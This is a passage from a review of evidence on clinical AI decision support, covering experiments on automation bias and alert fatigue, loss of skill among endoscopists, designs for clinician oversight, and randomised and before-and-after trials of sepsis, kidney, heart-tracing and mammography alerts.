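External validation compares a model's scores with what happened to patients. It does not compare patients whose doctors had the scores with patients whose doctors did not, so it cannot show whether the model improves care. Wong and colleagues state that they did not design their study to measure effects on outcomes such as death. A model can be accurate about patients whom doctors are already treating, as version 1 mostly was in Michigan. Staff may also ignore a correct alert or treat the patient too late to help.

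A model with disappointing accuracy can still be followed by better care. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined a model's alerts in two children's emergency departments. When nurses received an alert, they called the team together to discuss the child. The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported, but after the hospital introduced it, children with sepsis received their first intravenous fluids an average of 16.7 minutes sooner. They received antibiotics about ten minutes sooner, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could be due to chance. The team discussions or other changes over the three years studied may have helped as much as the model's scores did.

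## Experiments on how clinicians use predictions

Keeping a clinician in charge, which hospitals and developers often cite as a safeguard against a model's errors, helps only if the clinician can tell wrong predictions from right ones. In Obermeyer and colleagues' audit, for example, doctors did little to correct the spending model's scores.

Researchers use vignettes, written descriptions of patients whose correct diagnosis is known, to test how predictions affect clinicians' judgments. Clinicians judge some cases with no prediction, some with a sound prediction and some with a deliberately faulty one, sometimes with an explanation of the prediction. In the best designs, researchers randomly assign which version each clinician sees, so a large difference in accuracy is probably due to the prediction. Clinicians can err by following wrong output, which is called automation bias, or by dismissing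 correct output.

### Following a wrong prediction

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure to hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians used the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

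Without a prediction, the clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments, according to AHRQ PSNet (2024), an American government site on patient safety. Healthcare Dive reports that a sound model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and Patient Safety Learning (2023) reports that explanations did not reduce the harm.

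The loss from the biased model was therefore nearly four times the gain from the sound one. If one prediction in five came from the biased model, the losses would roughly cancel the gains (0.2 × 11.3 ≈ 0.8 × 2.9).

Dratsch and colleagues found much larger losses in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

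| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The product that supposedly made the suggestions did not exist, and users might soon stop trusting a real one that was wrong in 30% of cases.

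Radiology residents with more training were much less affected by wrong AI risk estimates in an experiment by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty residents chose the next step for 15 invented breast imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, the share of correct decisions by early-stage residents fell from 77.3% to 45.3%, and from 92% to 48% for malignant cases. Among residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation, the share fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

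Each group had only ten residents, and the task was easier to check than the one in Dratsch's study. The cases were written reports, and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, so a senior resident could notice that an estimate did not match the text. A radiologist reading a real mammogram has no such text to check an estimate against.

### Advice from general-purpose language models

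Many of the newer experiments use large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text and able to discuss a case in ordinary prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's own recommendations on six clinical vignettes, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. The doctors were free to ignore the recommendations.

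The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The second group received flawed advice on only half of its cases, so the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. But no group worked without the model, so the trial cannot show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have without the model.

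In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology first answered questions alone. They then saw the answer and cited sources from CORA, a language-model assistant, and could change their own answers. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

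Doctors adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and CORA was right. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases, so they did not follow CORA blindly, but they gave up a correct answer in about one case in three. The overall gain depended on CORA being right far more often than it was wrong.

Counting how often doctors agree with wrong advice exaggerates automation bias, because some would have made the same mistake anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had thirteen Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient while an AI assistant listened and produced possible diagnoses. To account for mistakes the doctors would have made without the AI, the researchers hid its diagnoses from them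 in about half the consultations.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations when the suggestion was shown and 38.8% when it was not. Showing the suggestion therefore explains at most about 17 of the 56 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the correct one, from 62.3% to 74.6%, although the doctors could not consult any other reference in either condition. The company that makes the assistant is among the study's affiliations.

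Specialists can also benefit overall from a model built for their own field. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read the same kinds of slides with and without the model's help. In 9.1% of 5,264 assisted readings, a wrong diagnosis became a correct one, and the model's help made the diagnosis worse in fewer readings than that.

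### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

An explanation should let a clinician see when a model has relied on the wrong thing, but Jabbour and colleagues' image-based explanations did not do this well enough to prevent the harm. Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* quotes Jabbour saying that researchers still have much to do before such tools provide explanations clinicians can understand. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons in which highlighting the region of an image that a model responded to also added little. The surgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and highlighting.

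Written explanations have had more effect. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The last column of the table shows the share of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses that the radiologists also made. Where this is a range, the share depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

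| Format | Gain in accuracy over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked, with short reasons | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct a model's errors. Their figures support this only weakly, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. The model, GPT-4, was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its steps (80% against 75%). The format's advantage held after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but not in an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

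Cited sources can make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked each doctor whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was right, doctors who had been wrong adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought a source supported it and in 34.0% if they did not. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their own answer in only 34.8% of cases if they thought a source supported CORA's answer, compared with 92.0% if they did not.

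The last two figures rest on 25 and 23 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may simply have been more plausible. Still, critics of opaque models ask doctors to check the sources, and doctors who did so abandoned a correct answer in 15 of those 23 decisions.

### Ignoring correct output

Doctors can also fail to benefit from advice better than their own judgement. In an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors worked through vignettes with or without access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access.

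Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language-model tool called AI Consult during real consultations to check the record as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell is optional to open, and a red alert blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

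The experts judged 716 of the 1,000 responses to be clinically unjustified. Since clinicians disregarded only 232 alerts, they had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of the unjustified responses. A hospital that counts only accepted and dismissed alerts would miss most of the unjustified responses.

#### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after receiving too many. Amusa and colleagues describe an early-warning score at two Duke University hospitals that produced 175,357 alerts in a year, with more than 100 in a day for some patients. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts. In other studies, staff overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. By contrast, the COMPOSER sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses acknowledged nearly all of these promptly and usually accepted them.

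Staff can dismiss most alerts without being careless. At the higher cut-off in the invented hospital, 84% of alerts are false, so a nurse with perfect judgement would dismiss that 84%. But tired staff may dismiss true and false alerts alike. At the lower cut-off, the model flags 240 patients with sepsis. If staff ignored 86% of alerts regardless of whether they were true, they would respond to only 34 of those patients.

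Evidence that false alerts reduce the response to true ones is mostly indirect. The Duke and San Diego systems differed in far more than the number of false alerts, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda's staff noticed the problem while testing AI Consult. When the tool raised concerns too readily, this was immediately obvious, and clinicians risked ignoring the alerts. The problem was worse because acknowledging a red alert triggered a check of the next part of the record before it was finished, which could produce another red alert. Engineers removed this trigger and relaxed the standard for a complete patient history.

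Even a moderate loss of attention can cancel the benefit of a lower cut-off. Suppose staff in the invented hospital respond to 90% of alerts at the higher cut-off and so reach 162 of the 180 flagged patients with sepsis. At the lower cut-off, they would reach fewer than 162 if their response rate fell below 68%, and they would still have many more false alerts.

### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on software may lose some of the skill needed to notice its mistakes. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which software can mark possible polyps on the screen as the doctor inspects the bowel. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of colonoscopies that experienced Polish doctors performed without such software, before and after their clinics introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found an adenoma,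 a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

The Polish study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. In a Norwegian study, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. At those rates, detection would drop by six percentage points if 15 of every 100 patients were from the second group instead of the first. That would be a large change in the mix of patients, so a smaller one could explain only part of the fall.

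The Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), is the closest thing to a replication. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software.

| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
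| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards. But the results are also consistent with a fall among the experienced doctors from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors also gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

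Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when their performance was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without the software did not decline after the software was introduced, though growing experience could again have hidden a loss.

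Clinicians may learn from some tools. Among Penda clinicians who could see AI Consult's output, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign of better practice. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up, which would improve their notes more than the care patients received.

### Comparing designs for oversight

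#### Showing the output after the clinician has decided

If a clinician commits to a judgement before seeing a model's output, the output cannot shape her first impression. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their initial answers and 82% after seeing the model's opinion. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

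Asking for the doctor's diagnoses first created a different problem, because GPT-4 often repeated them. Everett and colleagues had told GPT-4 to analyse the case independently, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it had received them, and in 3% when it had not. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model had a similar weakness, since its scores partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

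Having doctors commit to an answer before they see the model's prediction does not prevent automation bias either. All the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study committed first, and they still gave up about a third of the correct answers that CORA contradicted. Keeping the first answers does show which decisions the model changed, the kind of information that Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to record.

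#### Letting a nurse or response team screen alerts

At Duke, rapid response nurses monitor the Sepsis Watch model's results on a dashboard, so ward doctors do not receive every alert. Amusa and colleagues report that the nurses used it willingly, but this evidence comes from interviews and does not include how many alerts they handled or how many errors they caught. Sending alerts to nurses is not enough in itself, given the 86% dismissal rate at the same university. Screening probably works best when it is the nurse's main task and the model produces few alerts.

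#### Displaying uncertainty

Experiments so far offer little evidence that showing clinicians how sure a model is helps them give more weight to its confident predictions. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues showed residents an exact percentage risk, and the junior residents still followed wrong estimates. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses were the most likely to adopt the model's first choice when it was wrong, even though the list showed them alternatives.

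*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when a support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They tended to feel more confident when they used the system, but their confidence did not depend on whether its suggestion was correct. The system's developers now plan to display the model's certainty. This will help only if the displayed certainty is accurate, which was not the case for Eniolade's kidney models in Boston.

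#### Letting the model abstain

A model can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Chanda and colleagues had three doctors judge whether CORA's sources supported its answers to 192 questions. CORA was right in 92.9% of the supported answers and 65.8% of the unsupported ones. If it had withheld the 38 unsupported answers, doctors would have avoided about 13 wrong answers but lost about 25 right ones. About 11 wrong answers would have remained, all with sources that seemed to support them, which makes them the kind doctors find hardest to reject.

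Abstaining is therefore more useful when the clinician can manage well without help. It could also reduce trust, since Amusa and colleagues found that clinicians were more wary of predictions that seemed indeterminate. AI Consult uses a milder form of abstention, interrupting clinicians only for serious concerns. Clinicians had to open an earlier version themselves, and they did so in only about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct advice. In a study of the later version, independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, took part in the study.

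### From written cases to a busy ward

A vignette gives the doctor the relevant facts. On a ward, she has to question and examine the patient and decide which tests to order, and Everett and colleagues note that their experiment did not assess these tasks. Vignettes also usually leave out interruptions, other patients and the consequences of being wrong. These differences could make doctors more or less likely to follow a prediction, because a hurried doctor may accept advice without checking it or dismiss it without reading it.

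How often automation bias causes a wrong decision depends on how often the model is wrong, how often clinicians would otherwise have been right in those cases, and how often they then switch to the model's answer. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases, clinicians alone would be right in 70% of those, and they switch in 35% of those, the model causes a wrong decision in about 2.5% of all cases. Vignettes can estimate how often clinicians switch, but they are a poor guide to the first two figures because researchers choose the cases and often include far more model errors than a usable product would make. Most of the recent experiments also involve language models or images, and a sepsis score that appears every 15 minutes may affect clinicians differently.

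Evidence from real care is scarcer and less consistent. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a machine's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. As a result, patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting in 10% of cases. Unlike Dratsch's radiologists, these clinicians caught most of the errors.

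*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish notes by doctors who had received the chatbot's report from notes by doctors who had not, which suggests that the doctors did not copy its assessments. The result does not show that doctors checked the assessments, because the notes could also have been indistinguishable if busy doctors had not read the reports.

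## Trials and before-and-after studies of patient outcomes

To find out whether a model helps patients, researchers must compare patients whose clinicians received its output with similar patients whose clinicians did not. Randomisation is the best way to make the groups similar, because only chance decides which group each patient joins. Without it, researchers compare patients whose scores fall on either side of a cut-off, or patients treated before and after the model was introduced, and must argue that nothing else explains the difference in outcomes.

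Few models have been tested for their effect on patient outcomes. Taj, Osman and colleagues searched for studies of AI systems that general physicians and emergency staff used with adults (*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, 2026). They found nine up to May 2026, six of them randomised. One of the six, by Goh and colleagues, used written cases, so only five randomised trials involved patients.

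### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model in Cleveland

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a sepsis alert in the emergency department of MetroHealth in Cleveland from August to December 2019. The last digit of an internal ID number determined each patient's group. For one group, the alert put a flag on the department's tracking display and sent a message to a pharmacist. For the other, the system recorded the alert without showing it to anyone.

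The alert came from version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* names the product, and version 2 did not yet exist. This is the model that had an AUROC of 0.63 in Michigan. The trial's lead researcher gives fuller results in a lecture, Tarabichi (2021), in *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*:

| | Alert hidden (313 patients) | Alert shown (285 patients) | p-value |
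|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 0.011 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 31 (9.9%) | 17 (6.0%) | 0.077 |
| Returned to hospital within 28 days | 30.7% | 24.6% | 0.096 |

The differences in deaths and returns could be due to chance. Staff gave antibiotics and fluids to about the same share of patients in both groups, so the alert did not lead to obvious overtreatment.

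The pharmacist probably accounts for much of the gain. According to PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis in the Emergency Department*, the pharmacist reviewed the patient's record, spoke to the doctor and, if they suspected sepsis, helped speed up the blood tests and drugs. The median time from the alert to the antibiotic order was 0.6 hours when the alert was shown and 1.4 hours when it was hidden. The time from the order to the first dose was also shorter when the alert was shown, at 0.4 hours compared with 0.7. The model's ability to recognise sepsis contributed little to this second gain, because a doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection.

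The hospital had also chosen a favourable setting by using the model only in the emergency department, where sepsis models tend to do best. It first ran the model for nine months without showing staff the alerts. At a cut-off of 5, the model produced fewer than 12 alerts a day, and 54% of them came before the patient received antibiotics. Among patients with a suspected infection, it flagged 89.5% of those who later died or spent three days in intensive care, with a positive predictive value of 27%. A false alert took up a few minutes of a pharmacist's time. Patients the model missed received the department's usual care, which the hospital had standardised for both groups before the trial.

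Faster antibiotics are unlikely to explain the whole difference in outcomes. If each hour's delay raises mortality by 4%, as in the research that Dutta and colleagues cite, saving 0.7 hours would reduce a death rate of 9.9% to about 9.6%, not 6.0%. The rest may be due to chance or to other improvements in care that followed from the pharmacist's involvement. The trial also had no group in which a simpler rule alerted the pharmacist, so it cannot show how much the model contributed.

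### Other randomised trials of sepsis alerts

A trial in a Thai emergency department came closer to isolating the model's effect, because the comparison group had a conventional rule-based alert. Kijpaisalratana, Saoraya and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time machine learning-assisted sepsis alert enhances the timeliness of antibiotic administration*, randomised shifts rather than patients. Taj and colleagues report that 68.4% of 256 sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour on shifts with the model, compared with 60.1% of 318 on the other shifts. Within three hours, the figures were 94.5% and 89.0%.

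The model had an AUROC of 0.93, well above those of the simpler scores, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Staff in this department were already treating most patients within an hour, so even an accurate alert could save little time. An alert could save more time in Cleveland, where the usual wait was three hours.

The Thai result is also less reliable than the Cleveland one. Everyone could see which shifts had the new alert, and the analysis covered only patients with sepsis, whom staff identified after the shift had been assigned to a group. If the alert led staff to identify sepsis in different patients, the two groups were not quite comparable.

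*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested alerts from prediction models in four American children's emergency departments and found no benefit. The models predicted which children not yet in shock were likely to develop it. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every department starts without the alerts and the departments adopt them one after another in random order. Across 1,331 visits by children with suspected sepsis, staff gave antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour in 39.0% of visits with the alerts and 38.9% of visits without them.

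The odds of shock were 1.12 times as high with the alerts as without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.53 to 2.46, so the alerts could have caused a large benefit or a large harm. Staff described the alerts as valuable and unobtrusive, and all four departments were still using them six months later, although the trial had not shown that they reduced shock, so clinicians' approval is poor evidence that a tool works.

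The null result also casts doubt on the earlier before-and-after study of a vendor's model in two children's emergency departments, in which patients received antibiotics about ten minutes sooner with the model in use. Both studies may be right, because their models and responses to alerts differed. But the before-and-after study could not rule out that treatment was getting faster anyway.

### A kidney alert with more deaths at two hospitals

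Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a simple rule rather than a trained model. The record system checked for a rise in creatinine large enough to meet the standard definition of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often overlook. If it found one, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could place orders opened the patient's record. Clinicians could use the pop-up to add the diagnosis or open a linked set of tests.

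The rule flagged 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island, and all but 11 had the condition. Laboratory errors caused the 11 false alarms. The rule's positive predictive value was therefore 99.8%, much higher than that of any sepsis model.

The alerts did not improve patients' outcomes, although doctors responded to them. Doctors recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients in the alert group, compared with 63% of those whose alerts the system hid, and ordered more intravenous fluids and urine tests. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or suffered worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% in the other group.

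At the two hospitals without teaching programmes, more patients died in the alert group:

| Deaths within 14 days | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) |
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) |
| All six | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) |

Chance would rarely produce a difference as large as the one at the non-teaching hospitals (p = 0.003). Two years earlier, 8.6% of similar patients there had died, the same rate as in the hidden-alert group, so that group had not simply been lucky. But the researchers divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and the evidence that the effect differed among the six hospitals was borderline (p = 0.05). Wilson and colleagues call the finding a hypothesis, but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect".

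The researchers looked for an explanation and did not find one. Extra fluids could have overloaded patients' hearts and lungs, but the result did not change after allowing for fluids, the drugs patients received, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts. The pop-ups may have distracted doctors from more urgent problems or pushed them to do something unnecessary, but the data could not test either possibility. Larger teaching hospitals may have had better safeguards against such mistakes.

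The trial's safety checks were unlikely to catch the problem early. An outside board examined the data four times but never separately for each hospital, and the two hospitals contributed only 13% of patients. The ethics boards had also waived consent because they expected the alert to do no harm.

Later studies suggest that better advice is not enough to make kidney injury alerts reliably improve patient outcomes. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with a package of recommended care in a study of 2,208 adults. Treatment changed, but kidney function and other outcomes did not improve. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths. Patients with alerts were less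 likely to have their kidney injury worsen, but more likely to receive dialysis.

### Trials with heart tracings and mammograms

Trials of models that analyse heart tracings have produced the best randomised evidence of lives saved, and also a null result. Taj and colleagues describe a Taiwanese trial by Lin and colleagues with 15,965 hospital patients. For half of them, the doctor received the model's report, with a warning if the tracing suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. Most of the difference was among patients with high-risk tracings, as would be expected if the warnings caused it. Fewer patients died in the group with warnings even though a warning could have persuaded doctors to give up on a patient, making the prediction self-fulfilling.

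In another Taiwanese trial, by Tsai and colleagues, the model warned doctors who were not heart specialists when a patient's heart was probably pumping weakly. Doctors diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of patients with the warnings and 1.1% without them, but death rates within 30 days were almost the same (4.3% and 4.5%). Four extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients could hardly change the whole group's death rate in a month. Taj and colleagues also rate this trial at high risk of bias because its reported main outcome differed from the registered one.

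The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden was much larger. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the trial, software scored each mammogram's risk of cancer to decide whether one or two radiologists should read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says using the software reduced the reading work by 44%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

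| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be chance, although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher, and it did, since the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. That is a good result for a method that needs far fewer readings. Specificity also did not fall when radiologists used a real product, which is reassuring because wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment.

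The effect on women's survival is less clear. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found after the two-year follow-up, or never. Early detection may save lives if a cancer would otherwise have been found later, but treating one that would never have been found only harms the patient. The position paper favours the view that AI mostly found cancers earlier, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. However, slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble can look the same, and they count as successes in the sensitivity figure. Fewer cancers in the AI group at the next round of screening would suggest that the software had mostly found cancers earlier.

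### Patients just above and just below a cut-off

The closest substitute for randomisation is to compare patients on either side of a cut-off score. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) did this with the Epic Deterioration Index on four general medical wards of one academic hospital. An alert prompted nurses and doctors to review the patient together. Of 9,938 patients admitted, 963 had scores close enough to the cut-off for the main analysis.

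At the cut-off, the alert led to a 10.4-percentage-point reduction in the share of patients whose care had to be escalated. Patients' recorded characteristics showed no sudden change at that score, which supports the comparison. But the confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. Patients with much higher scores may gain less, because staff can already see how ill they are.

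The outcome, escalation, is also hard to interpret because it included calls to the rapid response team, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. Preventing an arrest is clearly good for the patient. But if nurses and doctors were already discussing a patient because of the alert, they may have had less reason to call the rapid response team, and the missing call would count as a benefit even if the patient was no better.

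### Before-and-after studies

RWJBarnabas Health, the New Jersey hospital group, sends alerts from the same index to its rapid response teams and intended the teams to be called more often. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) summarises a study in *NEJM AI* of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the alerts began, the teams attended 37.5% of high-risk patients' stays, up from 25.3%, and deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

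If the alerts caused the whole fall in mortality, they prevented one death for every 22 high-risk patients. But the same programme also trained the group's staff, made them more aware of deterioration and changed how notifications reached the teams, and each of these could account for part of the fall. The researchers credit the combination, and O'Mahony, the senior author, says the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". A hospital that introduced only the alerts could not expect the same result.

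The earlier and later patients also differed. The unadjusted figures correspond to a 24% fall in the odds of death, compared with 18% after adjustment for risk. Recorded differences between the patients therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent improvement, and adjustment cannot account for unrecorded differences.

Selecting patients by their score can also bias the comparison. Suppose that 1,000 patients reach the top risk category in the first period and 231 of them die. After the programme starts, nurses check vital signs more often, so the software detects brief changes it would previously have missed. In the second period, 1,000 similar patients reach the top category and 231 die, but the extra checks add 250 patients who are less ill, of whom ten die. The death rate among high-risk patients falls from 23.1% to 19.3% (241 of 1,250), although the programme has saved nobody.

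The bias can also lead the study to understate the benefit. If early treatment keeps moderately ill patients out of the top category, the patients who still reach it will be sicker, on average, than those who reached it before. Counting deaths among all admitted patients would avoid both problems. Counting deaths after discharge would also help, because a visit from the team may lead a family to choose hospice care, and deaths in a hospice are not counted as hospital deaths.

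Such comparisons are more reliable when hospitals introduce alerts at different times, because hospitals with the alerts can be compared with those still without them. Taj and colleagues describe a study by Escobar and colleagues of 19 American hospitals that introduced the Advance Alert Monitor in this way. Nurses in a remote centre reviewed the model's hourly scores and contacted the hospital's rapid response team when they were concerned. Among 43,949 stays in which the score reached the cut-off, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the system was running (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). General improvement in care over the years is less likely to explain this result than the one at RWJBarnabas. But the hospitals did not start in random order, and the study still selected patients by score.

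#### COMPOSER in San Diego

Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared sepsis patients before and after two emergency departments at the University of California, San Diego began using alerts from the COMPOSER model. They used a statistical model of the earlier data to forecast what the later death rate would have been without the alerts. The actual death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than the forecast (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5).

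This method allows for trends that had already begun, but anything else that changed when the alerts started would look like an effect of the model. The alerts could also have changed who counted as a sepsis patient under Sepsis-3. If they prompted staff to order cultures and antibiotics for milder cases, the death rate among sepsis patients would fall even if the same number died. Tarabichi suggests in a lecture that more frequent diagnosis may be one reason sepsis mortality seems to fall year after year.

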